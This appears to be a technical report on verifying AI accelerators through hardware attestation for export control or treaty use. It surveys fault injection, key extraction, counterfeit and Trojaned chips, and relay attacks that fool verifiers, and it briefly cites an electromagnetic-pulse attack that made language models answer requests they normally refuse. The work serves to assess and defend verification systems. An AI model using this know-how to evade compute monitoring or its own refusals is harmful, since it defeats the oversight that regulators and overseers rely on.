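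Random delays force the attacker to guess when the check will happen. If the right moment could fall in any of 100 positions, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt drops to 1 in 100,000, and the average time to succeed rises from 17 minutes to 28 hours. An attacker who can observe the delay regains the original odds. Hextree found that side-channel measurements revealed information about the RP2350's random delays.

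Microsoft's Xbox One games console combined several of these defences and resisted attack for about 12 years. In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed an attack on its read-only startup code that used two voltage glitches, one to switch off memory protection and one to divert the processor to unapproved code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts each glitch's success rate at about 1%, or 1 in 10,000 for the pair. At one attempt a second, the attack would succeed in less than three hours on average. Gaasedelen used power measurements and other signals to overcome the console's random delays, but finding reliable settings took millions of attempts.

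Most of the effort in such an attack goes into discovering it. Muench, who found the RP2350's restart weakness, spent several months on the challenge. After the results were public, a hobbyist reported a 2.5% success rate in mkesenheimer's *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*. As with probing, an owner with thousands of identical AI chips could discover the attack once and reuse it on all of them.

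### AI accelerators

Nobody appears to have published a successful fault attack on the startup checks of a data-centre AI accelerator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites studies of Nvidia GPUs that cover electromagnetic leakage, weak isolation between users, leaks through shared caches and code injection, but none on glitching the root of trust.

The nearest precedent is an attack on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip for vehicles and other machines that Tesla used in its Autopilot system. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) bypassed the chip's entire startup security with voltage glitches. It also revealed a hidden startup program that Nvidia used for testing and disabled with fuses before sale. More recently, *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used electromagnetic pulses on two newer Nvidia modules for robots and other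 devices to make language models answer requests they would normally refuse. It did not attack the startup process.

Software can also cause faults in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that neighbouring cells lose charge and change value. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses this attack on GPUs to gain privileges that the attacker's program shouldn't have. This differs from glitching the root of trust, and it doesn't show that anyone can make a GPU start unapproved firmware.

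On an H100, an attacker would probably target the read-only code of the Foundation Security Processor. A fault in the external root of trust on the circuit board would be less useful, because that chip doesn't hold the GPU's device key. Even a successful fault inside the GPU might not yield the key, because the attestation key depends on the firmware. Unapproved firmware would also have to reach the fused secret or falsify its own measurement, and there is no public information on whether the hardware blocks both.

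Nvidia has at least worked on the problem. Buhren and Krachenfels cite an Nvidia patent for a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other's voltage. The patent doesn't show that the H100 contains this circuit, and the RP2350 shows that sensors need testing by outsiders. An AI accelerator's security features may well be better than a cheap microcontroller's, but no comparable public contest has tested them.

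### AMD's microcode signature flaw

Attackers don't need a glitch if the signature check is badly designed. In February 2025, Google and AMD disclosed a flaw in the check meant to ensure that AMD processors accept only microcode updates signed by AMD.

To check an update, the processor used CMAC to hash AMD's public key and the update's contents. CMAC is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows that key can find two inputs with the same output, so CMAC is not a secure hash function.

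In a toy version, the calculation starts at 0. For each number in a message, it adds the number to the running result, multiplies by a secret key of 7, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. An approved message of 4 and 9 gives 28 after the first number and 57 after the second. An attacker wants the message to begin with 30, which gives 8. The approved message had reached 28 + 9 = 37 before its last multiplication, so the attacker chooses 29 as the second number, because 8 + 29 is also 37. The altered message therefore also ends at 57. The attacker needs the key to work out the 28 and the 8.

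Every processor that performs the check has to contain the CMAC key, so extracting it from one would expose all the others that share it. Google's researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example from a NIST publication, and that AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), which excerpts Google's account, reports that the researchers made new public keys with the same hash as AMD's. Because the hashes matched, the processor accepted a false key without the fault that the glitch attack needed.

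The attacker needs administrator rights on the server but doesn't have to physically open it. Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161* describes the result as a loss of confidentiality and integrity for confidential virtual machines. AMD's security processor still holds the signing key, so the flaw doesn't directly let an attacker copy it. But a machine running malicious microcode could present a genuine attestation without providing the isolation customers expect.

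Controlling a processor's microcode can also let an attacker extract its root secrets. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026, a researcher named Ermolov used arbitrary microcode to extract an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. Intel can't replace that key with an update because the key is stored in hardware fuses.

### Which flaws can a manufacturer patch?

AMD could repair its microcode check because other updatable firmware runs before the main processor cores accept new microcode. The fix installs a secure hash function before the cores do so. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that a complete fix requires a BIOS update (new startup firmware from the computer's manufacturer), not just an operating-system update.

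| Attack | Access | Repair for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch on AMD's security processor | Opened server | None for the read-only code or the fused secrets |
| Glitches on the Xbox One | Opened console | None for the read-only code |
| Faults on the RP2350 | Chip in hand, with its package partly ground away for the laser | Switching off vulnerable functions blocks some attacks |
| AMD microcode flaw | Administrator rights | BIOS update |

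An owner who wants to exploit a flaw has no reason to install the update that fixes it, so the verifier has to require it. Reports from AMD's newer confidential virtual machines list the microcode's security version, which lets a verifier reject machines that are out of date. This check doesn't work if the owner has already copied the secrets used to derive the signing keys.

Flaws in read-only code can be fixed only in a new revision of the chip. Muench and colleagues list two later revisions of the RP2350 that together fix all four fault attacks. A verifier of AI chips could benefit from such a revision only if the manufacturer's certificate showed each chip's revision. Older chips would remain vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

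## Counterfeit, altered and swapped chips

Key extraction and fault injection are attacks on a chip that left the factory as designed. Other chips may be fakes, which attestation reliably detects. It does not reliably detect a chip whose circuits differ from the design, a key that somebody at the factory copied, or an owner who lets genuine chips answer the verifier while other chips do the work.

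| Problem | Does attestation detect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fake chip has no valid key | Yes | It can't produce a signature that leads back to the manufacturer's root key |
| A chip has a genuine key but altered circuits | No | Measurements cover firmware and configuration, not circuits |
| Someone copied a genuine chip's key during manufacture | No | The copy produces valid signatures |
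| A registered chip answers while unregistered chips do the work | No | Everything in the report is true |

Fakes include old GPUs with new labels and dummy boards that an owner puts in the racks after selling the real GPUs. A cheaper GPU of the same generation would have a valid key, but the verification result would show its true model. A fake can still pass by using a key copied from a real GPU or by relaying a real GPU's answer.

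Altered circuits escape detection because the production line certifies any chip that works and responds correctly to requests, without examining its transistors. An altered chip therefore gets a genuine certificate. It also runs the approved firmware, so its measurements match.

A key copied at the factory has the same effect as one the owner extracts later, but guarding the chip after delivery doesn't prevent the copying.

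A company can hide chips without forging anything by leaving them unregistered. Suppose it registers 1,000 GPUs and smuggles in another 5,000. The registered GPUs can give accurate responses to every challenge, but no report will cover the others. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical way to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

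### From design to data centre

Flashbots follows a chip with a TEE from its design to its first attestation. Software turns the design team's code into a layout made of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple operations. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the layout layer by layer. The chip then gets its key, and other companies package and test the chip. The attestation service receives a database of public keys, which it later uses to check the chips' reports.

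The chip changes hands again when companies build it into a server, repair it or resell it. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that no single company sees the whole path, and that replacement parts can be harder to trace than original ones.

| Step | Who handles the chip or its design | Secret at risk | What someone could alter or replace |
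|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design team, suppliers of ready-made circuits and design software | Future keys, if someone rigs the noise circuit | The chip's logic |
| Fabrication | Foundry, anyone who can reach the files sent to it | Any key built into the logic | The layout |
| Key generation | Whoever runs the provisioning equipment | An injected secret, or one in an unlocked chip | The public key submitted for certification |
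| Packaging and testing | Up to ten parties | A secret in an unprotected chip | The chip, or its test results |
| Assembly and delivery | Board and server makers, distributors | A secret extracted on the way | The chip, the board or the firmware |
| Installation and repair | Data-centre operator, repair companies | A secret extracted on site | The chip, the board or the firmware |
| Attestation | Attestation service | None in the chip | The database of public keys, or the verdict |

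One company may fill several of these roles. Intel designs and makes its own processors and also runs an attestation service, while Nvidia has foundries make its GPUs. With fewer companies involved, there are fewer outsiders to worry about, but one dishonest company could do more without help.

If the chip generates its key only when it reaches the buyer or an inspector, as Flashbots suggests, the people who handled it earlier have no key to copy. But someone trustworthy then has to be present to record the new public key, and an earlier handler could still have altered the circuit that generates the key.

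### Keys copied at the factory

Android phones are a practical example of factory copying. Google required makers of newer phones to install attestation keys that it supplied, with each key shared by a batch of devices (Google, 2019). It listed accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction as reasons to revoke a key.

According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, if a phone maker or one of its suppliers handles attestation keys in unencrypted files outside controlled testing, someone can copy a file onto other devices. Those devices then produce attestations that look valid until Google revokes the key. Google forbids unencrypted key files on phones for sale, but automated tests generally can't confirm that a maker has complied, so Google relies partly on makers' assurances and on audits.

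Google (2022) described a replacement in which each phone generates its own key pair and the factory records only the public key. Google's servers use that record when they later supply the phone with attestation keys. Android 15 requires this system, which removes the file that people were copying, but Google still has to trust factories to send it public keys from real phones.

### Stolen signing keys

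A stolen manufacturer's key can do more damage than a key copied from one chip, because it can undermine every product that depends on it.

In March 2023, attackers broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that a group called Money Message demanded $4 million. The group then began publishing the stolen data, saying that MSI had decided not to pay. The security firm Binarly found private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, as well as keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot that checks the first firmware a computer runs. Early reports listed 116 products with leaked Boot Guard keys, but Binarly (2023) later listed 166.

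Intel told the website ServeTheHome that computer manufacturers, not Intel, generate these keys (*Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked*, 2023). This limited the damage to products that relied on the leaked keys. But Boot Guard compares the key with a hash in the machine's fuses, which nobody can change after manufacture. MSI therefore can't switch the affected machines to a new key, and anyone with the old one can sign malicious startup firmware that those machines will accept. Experts quoted in Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* expected the affected devices to remain highly vulnerable.

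The consequences of a similar theft from a maker of AI chips would depend on which key the thieves took. An owner with the key that signs firmware could run altered firmware, but a chip that uses DICE would still report that firmware's hash, provided that the chip's read-only code measures it. Someone with the key that signs reference values could add that hash to the approved list.

The key that signs chips' certificates would be the most damaging one to lose, because a thief could use it to give any number of fake chips valid identities. An export office could protect itself by recording each chip's public key at the time of sale and rejecting any other key. Recording only serial numbers wouldn't be enough, since the thief could certify a new key under a registered serial number. The manufacturer could revoke the stolen key's certificate, but every genuine chip certified with that key would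 then fail attestation too.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, harmful change to a chip's circuits. It might switch the chip off on command or leak information. In a chip that produces attestations, it could reveal the device key, make the noise circuit's output predictable or disable a glitch detector. Many Trojans do nothing until a rare input activates them, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal them.

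Most chip owners cannot alter silicon, so hardware Trojans mainly concern treaty inspectors who distrust the manufacturer and buyers who fear that the manufacturer's government had a kill switch added.

In the NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) conclude that someone can insert a Trojan circuit in the chip only before packaging, during design, integration of outside circuits or manufacturing. They rate the threat at 10 if dishonest people at all three stages collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These ratings are a ranking based on judgement, not measurements. They consider the designer more dangerous because designers know which inputs are rare enough to activate a Trojan unnoticed, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry that inspectors may spot.

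### How well inspection finds them

An inspector can photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with the design file to look for changes made after the design stage. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on four chips from successive process generations. The generations are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.

In an experiment described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), one group made ten changes to the design file for each chip, adding four standard cells and replacing six. The researchers changed the files because they couldn't alter finished chips, and either change creates the same kind of mismatch. A second group, who didn't know what had changed, milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip. They photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope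 and used software to compare every cell with the file.

They found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust caused some of the false alarms, and on that chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells.

It wasn't clear whether better pictures would have revealed the missing three. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their software reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. It averages 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then checks whether a cell fits some other type better than the one in the design file.

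| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
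| False alarms about replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| Pairs of different cells with identical vias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The new method found every replaced cell, though bright spots in the 65 nm images caused thousands of false alarms. But the changes made in 2023 were at random positions. A real attacker would choose cells that look alike, and the last row of the table shows that such cells exist. They are mostly pairs with opposite functions, such as a circuit that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. A method that uses only vias can't distinguish two cell types with identical vias, however good the images are.

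Dorschel and colleagues showed what an attacker could do with such pairs by designing a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. In a root of trust, any program could then read the secret keys. The researchers simulated the altered designs but didn't manufacture them. A tester would discover this simple backdoor by running a program that tried something forbidden. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more swapped cells.

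The defence adds little to the chip's size or power use if the designer plans for it. Leaving the nine types of cell in the lookalike pairs out of the 28 nm design made the chip 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as circuits shrink. This is a prediction, since they tested only one design at 28 nm, but it is worrying because foundries make leading AI chips on much denser processes. The study also left out subtler attacks in which a dishonest foundry changes the chemical treatment of the silicon. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but it is expensive.

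Size is another obstacle, because the imaged area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre and an H100 covers about 814. At the same pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the H100's finer features would probably slow the work further. An inspector could concentrate on the circuits that hold the key, but a Trojan elsewhere on the chip might still matter.

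### Trojans already in the design

If a dishonest designer put the Trojan in the design file, the chip and the file will match, so finding it requires examining the design itself before manufacture. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine an AI accelerator design that Nvidia has published. Their system proposed threats, wrote tests and ran them in simulation. It found that the module receiving configuration commands never checks whether the sender has permission, and 30 of 31 test commands reached the circuits behind it.

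This is a weakness, not a Trojan, and other parts of a finished chip might block such commands. Still, the experiment shows that AI can do some of the work of reviewing a design. Outsiders can't repeat it on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, though, because those designs are closed.

Foundries also keep layouts secret, so most inspectors have no file to compare images against. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could give a few chosen verifiers access to the layout, and that one honest verifier might be enough to expose a false match. Under a treaty, each side would presumably want to choose some of the verifiers.

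### Why imaging destroys the chip

Electrons don't travel far into solid material, so an electron microscope images only the surface. Mapping a chip in three dimensions with one means removing the chip layer by layer, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains. Puschner and colleagues needed only the lowest layer, but they still had to remove the silicon beneath it.

Nobody has therefore imaged any of the chips in use, so an inspector has to generalise from a sample. This is easier for Trojans than for many other defects, because a foundry prints every chip in a production run from the same masks, which are stencils for the circuits. A change to the masks affects all of the chips, so examining one could reveal it. But a foundry could make a second set of masks for a few chips intended for a particular buyer. Flashbots proposes assigning chips to buyers at random, so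 that a dishonest manufacturer can't direct the altered ones to a chosen buyer.

A destroyed sample also makes poor evidence in a dispute. Flashbots notes that nothing ties the pictures to a particular chip's identity, and a second inspector can't repeat the examination. A government accused of tampering could say the pictures came from another chip.

Methods that leave the chip intact are less developed. Infrared light passes through silicon and can show from the back where the transistors are, but not how the wires connect them. Infrared imaging might reveal a Trojan with a large trigger, such as a circuit that waits for one particular 64-bit value. Flashbots estimates that such a circuit needs more than 400 transistors, far more than the swapped cells in Ibex. Imaging also requires exposing the back of the chip, which conflicts with coverings meant to show tampering.

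X-rays give much sharper pictures. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, but on a sample less than 5 micrometres across that they had cut from a chip. An H100's area is tens of millions of times larger than the sample's. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which better equipment could in theory cut to one, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. A related technique can image a flat chip without cutting out a sample, and reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made with a 16 nm process. Both techniques need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

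Measuring power use is much cheaper. Thummala and colleagues record how a chip's power use varies during a standard task, train a model on recordings from untampered chips and flag any chip whose power use differs. They intend the method to select chips for forensic examination, which takes days to weeks per device. So far they have tested it only on microcontrollers. It also requires some chips known to be untampered, which an inspector who distrusts the whole production run doesn't have.

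### Recognising a GPU by its timing

PUFs use a chip's physical traits internally to produce a key. Tee and Happel propose measuring such traits from outside. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also proposes this, using an ordinary program that needs no key from the manufacturer.

A GPU's many processing units sit at slightly different distances from each part of its memory. A program makes each unit read from a series of memory locations and records how many clock cycles each read takes. The resulting table of delays is the GPU's fingerprint. The program summarises the table and hashes the summary together with its own code and settings. A verifier doesn't need a GPU to compare the summary with an earlier one.

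The fingerprint was very stable in a six-hour, full-load test on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. A processing unit's average delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the time a read takes. To test whether fingerprints differ between GPUs, the researchers compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation model. A classifier used each processing unit's pattern of delays to identify which card the unit was on, and was right for all 358 units across the two cards.

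That perfect score came from telling apart two different products, which have different numbers of units and amounts of memory. An export office has the harder task of telling one H100 from thousands of others. The paper gives no error rate for two GPUs of the same model and relies instead on earlier studies of side-channel attacks on GPUs. It also includes no test of whether a fingerprint survives years of ageing.

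The method looks more useful for checking a GPU's model. The delays on an H200 showed two groups of 66 units, each about 31 cycles slower to reach the other group's part of the memory than its own. A B200 had two groups of 74, and the older V100 had no such split. A cloud customer could use these differences to detect that a provider had substituted an older GPU.

A dishonest owner could probably imitate the fingerprint by recording the list of numbers sent to the verifier once, then sending it again from a laptop with a little random variation added. The hashes show only that nobody changed the numbers after the program hashed them, not that a GPU produced them. The paper doesn't test forged timings and describes the method as suitable for cooperative operators.

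The paper argues that the fingerprint prevents relay attacks, because a different GPU at the approved site would have the wrong delays. But an owner could leave an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer the network tests that establish location, while the registered GPU runs the timing program in another country and sends back its results. The verifier would receive the right fingerprint and the right location from two different machines. Using a new random test each time, as Tee and Happel suggest, would prevent the owner from replaying an old recording, but the distant GPU could still run the new test.

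## Tying a report to the machine and workload it describes

A GPU that runs a timing test on behalf of a machine in another country can also sign an attestation report for that machine. This relay attack doesn't require stealing a key or altering a chip. Everything in the report is true of the GPU that signed it, but the verifier wrongly applies the report to the other machine.

### The cuckoo attack

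Bryan Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The paper is about the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many ordinary computers that holds a key and signs measurements of the computer's software.

Suppose Alice wants to check her computer before typing in a password. A small device that she trusts sends a nonce to the computer's TPM. Malware on the computer intercepts the nonce and forwards it to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and runs clean software. The second computer's TPM signs the nonce and its clean measurements, and the malware passes the answer to Alice's device. The certificate is genuine, the signature is valid and the nonce is correct, so Alice types her password and the malware records it.

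The nonce shows that a TPM signed the answer after Alice's device sent the challenge, which rules out an old recording. But the answer depends only on the nonce, the TPM's key and the measurements, so it would be the same whatever route the nonce had taken. The certificate guarantees only that the key belongs to some TPM, not that this TPM is the one in Alice's computer.

Parno wrote out Alice's reasoning in formal logic and found that one rule caused the trouble. Write C for a computer and T for a TPM:

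CompSaysOn(C, T) → On(T, C)

In words, if software on C reports that T is installed there, then T is installed there. With malware on Alice's computer, this rule leads to the contradictory conclusion that the computer is both trustworthy and untrustworthy. One of Parno's replacements relies on a person p:

TrustedPerson(p) and PersonSaysOn(p, T, C) → On(T, C)

Alice needs either someone she trusts to vouch that this particular TPM is in this particular computer, or a dedicated wire from her device to the TPM. The wire would work because the malware couldn't redirect the connection.

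The simpler remedies each have a weakness, and Parno considered none of the available solutions fully satisfying. Alice could disconnect her computer from the network, but the attacker might already have extracted the key from their own TPM and given it to the malware. She could insist on a quick answer, but TPMs at the time took half a second or more to sign, which could mask the delay of relaying her request to a distant TPM. Manufacturers could print a hash of the computer's identity on its case for users to photograph, but on a public machine an attacker could cover the label with another one.

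Unlike Alice with her own computer, an export office can't vouch for the physical security of the servers, so it would need an inspector to read each GPU's public key on site and record which server the GPU is in. The office could then reject answers from any other GPU, but it still couldn't tell whether the recorded GPU had moved since the visit.

### The borrowed GPU report in TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues used a borrowed GPU report against dstack as part of TEE.fail. Dstack is a Phala Network toolkit for running software inside Intel TDX virtual machines with few code changes. A user who wants to keep conversations with a language model private can request two reports, one showing that the CPU is isolating the virtual machine and one showing that the GPU is in confidential mode.

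The researchers signed a false CPU report with the Intel key they had extracted from a server's memory, and presented a GPU report from a genuine Nvidia GPU in a different computer. They then ran two applications, a chat interface for a language model and a service for hosting Jupyter notebooks (documents that contain runnable code). Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE, so whoever operated the machine could have read everything the users typed.

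The GPU report was authentic, but it didn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU was serving. Wombatech quotes the researchers as saying "we don't even own a GPU to begin with". An attacker could presumably rent a confidential GPU for an hour to get a report. Renting one is much cheaper than extracting a GPU's device key, and Nvidia would have no stolen key to revoke.

Nvidia responded that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. That is reasonable, since the researchers also needed a forged CPU report. But this makes the value of Nvidia's attestation depend on a key in another company's processor, and the researchers had already extracted that key.

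### Binding the GPU to its host

Intel states that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and relies on the CPU to establish trust in it. However, Intel's verification service collects CPU and GPU evidence independently, and its documentation allows for the GPU to be in a remote server. The customer receives both results in one signed token. If both reports contain the customer's nonce, both are recent, but they may still come from different machines.

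Software inside the virtual machine can supply the missing link:

1. The CPU measures the virtual machine at launch, including the program that will check the GPU.
2. That program requests the GPU's report and verifies it.
3. The program and the GPU agree on a secret session key. The GPU signs its part of the exchange, so a device without a certified key can't take its place.
4. The program hashes the nonce, its own public key and the GPU's public key together. The CPU includes this hash in its signed report, which has space for data that the virtual machine chooses.

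The user then encrypts data with the program's public key. Only the measured program can decrypt the data, and it sends the data only through the encrypted session with the GPU.

Several recent designs give the CPU this central role. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large AI models, treats the connection to the GPU as untrusted until the virtual machine obtains evidence of the GPU's configuration. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software across many servers, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each server and treats the CPU as the trust anchor.

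| Attack | Two separate reports | Reports bound to one encrypted session |
|---|---|---|
| The host shows a genuine GPU's report but attaches an unprotected GPU | Can succeed | Fails, because the unprotected GPU can't complete the key exchange |
| The host relays the whole session to a genuine GPU elsewhere | Can succeed | Can succeed, but the host can't read the data |
| The owner forges the CPU's report with a stolen key | Can succeed | Can succeed |

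A cloud customer may accept the relayed session, since a genuine GPU still protects the data even if it is in another building. But an export office would object, because it wants to establish where the GPU is.

Binding fails if the CPU report is forged, because the software that is supposed to check the GPU may not exist. An ordinary program on an unprotected machine can create the public key, put any hash in the forged report and decrypt whatever the user sends. Nvidia could make this harder by having the GPU sign a description of its current session. The attacker would then need a live connection to a genuine GPU as well as an old report from one. But the attacker's program would be at the other end of that connection and would hold the session key.

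Another way to detect a relay is to use a secret that only one machine can derive. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), a program in a TEE receives the verifier's challenge and asks a helper to produce the evidence. The helper has its own TEE, which encrypts the nonce with a key derived from the machine. The program can derive the same key only if it is on the same machine, so decryption fails if an attacker has relayed the request to another one. Extending this to GPUs would take a new arrangement between manufacturers, because an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU don't derive their keys from a common secret. Someone who could read the derived key from memory could imitate the right machine.

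*Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds a second root of trust, either the physical server's TPM or a virtual TPM supplied by the cloud provider. Some measurements appear in both the TPM's records and the virtual machine's report, so a verifier can compare them to link the virtual machine to the server it runs on. A thief with Intel's key would then have to defeat the TPM too. The design assumes that the cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, which suits a customer who trusts the provider. Under export controls, the provider may be the owner being inspected, so someone else would have to issue the certificate and confirm that the TPM was in the right server.

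### TDISP and TEE-IO

Nvidia's GPUs can't currently read a virtual machine's private memory, so they exchange data with it through the shared buffer described earlier. Yin and Wang measured a fixed delay of roughly 330 microseconds for each transfer, however small.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard from the industry body PCI-SIG, moves much of this work into hardware. Trusted firmware on the CPU first authenticates the device and sets up encryption on the link between them. The device then locks its configuration and reports it to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts the report, the device may read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. A later change to the locked settings ends the trusted connection. TEE-IO is the general name for the processor and device features that support this kind of connection.

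This helps attestation because the CPU's own hardware and firmware control which device is attached, whereas today the connection passes through software that the host can interfere with. An owner who controlled only the host's software would find it much harder to present a report from one GPU while using another.

According to Yin and Wang, TEE-IO had not shipped in mainline software as of May 2026. Their tests on two kinds of Blackwell server used the older shared-memory method, and they left TEE-IO to future work. A verifier therefore can't assume that a Blackwell report comes from a machine with a TDISP connection.

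TDISP also doesn't protect against a stolen host key. The remote verifier learns about the connection from a report that the CPU signs, so a thief with the signing key can sign a report of a connection that doesn't exist. The verifier would need some other reason to trust the CPU, such as a list of processors that an inspector has examined and kept under guard.

### The switches between GPUs

Large training runs use many GPUs, so a verifier also has to know how they are connected. On the eight-GPU B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the operator's grouping software, Fabric Manager, offered 15 possible groups: one with all eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each and eight with one each.

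The isolation appeared to work. When two customers each had a pair of GPUs at the same time, each saw only their own pair. Data moved between the two GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second, and a customer would be unlikely to want to give up that speed for simpler attestation.

| A customer can verify | A customer can't verify |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's report from the CPU | Which version of Fabric Manager is running |
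| Each GPU's report, confidential mode and readiness | How the operator has configured Fabric Manager |
| The connections and health status visible from inside the virtual machine | The routing tables that decide where NVLink traffic can go |

Yin and Wang did not demonstrate an attack that exploits this gap in the evidence. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic, so sending data to the wrong GPU does not necessarily reveal its contents. Hopper was simpler because one customer received all of a server's connected GPUs.

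Yin and Wang of Phala suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can attest to its own software and having it sign the routing tables. TDISP might eventually help with the switches too. Even then, the signed tables would cover only the connections inside one server, and a large training run also sends data between servers over an ordinary network.

### From firmware to a record of work

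Nvidia's measurements describe the GPU's firmware and configuration, so a GPU that has spent a month training a forbidden model can produce the same measurements as one that has been idle since it started. The CPU's launch measurement is more informative because it covers the software in the virtual machine, but that software may download a training program after the measurement is taken.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are trying to tie a report to the machine and workload it describes. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, along with a new session key. The session key then signs all code and data that the machine loads for training. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that they match the signatures.

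The software can also chain the log entries together so that nobody can quietly remove one. If Lₙ is the value after n entries and H is a hash function, then

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, entry n)

Deleting or changing any entry alters every later value, including the final one that the machine signs. This protects existing entries, but the log is complete only if the measured software refuses to run anything it hasn't logged.

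Someone also has to read the logs, and Petrie and Aarne warn that skilled engineers could need a lot of time to check that a developer hasn't subtly designed the code to hide a violation. They consider automated checks inside the TEE, which could certify that a run complied without revealing the model. Another option is to hash the contents of memory at random moments and store the hashes in secure hardware. The developer would later have to produce the full contents, along with the code and data needed to explain how each snapshot led to the next.

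All of these methods require the developer to use the monitored software. A TEE can provide evidence about a run inside it, but it doesn't stop the owner from restarting the same GPUs with other software. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. They doubt the records would withstand a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

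### Showing that a run stayed within a limit

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 GPUs working together would reach the limit in about 290 days. To show that a run stayed within the limit, the developer would need a trustworthy count from each GPU and a trustworthy record of which GPUs worked on the same model.

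Confidential mode makes the counting harder. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia disables its tools for tracing what a GPU executes, because detailed measurements could leak protected data. They had to turn on debug mode to time individual commands, and a careful verifier would normally reject that mode. A treaty counter would probably need new firmware that released only an occasional total.

A cruder method needs no counter, because N chips with a top speed of r operations a second can't perform more than N × r × t operations in t seconds. An inspector could assume that every chip ran at full speed throughout, but this would count idle hours and chips that were serving customers against the developer. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that says it uses 20% of a data centre for training and 80% for answering users' requests, when the whole data centre is working on one training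 run. A company could also describe consecutive parts of one large run as unrelated smaller runs.

Both methods depend on a complete list of chips. Suppose 10,000 declared GPUs report 8 × 10²⁵ operations, while 5,000 undeclared ones contribute another 4 × 10²⁵ to the same model. The run has exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ operations by 20%, even though every signed report is correct. The inspector would need sales records, customs data or a search for hidden data centres to discover this.

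### flexHEG's guarantee processor

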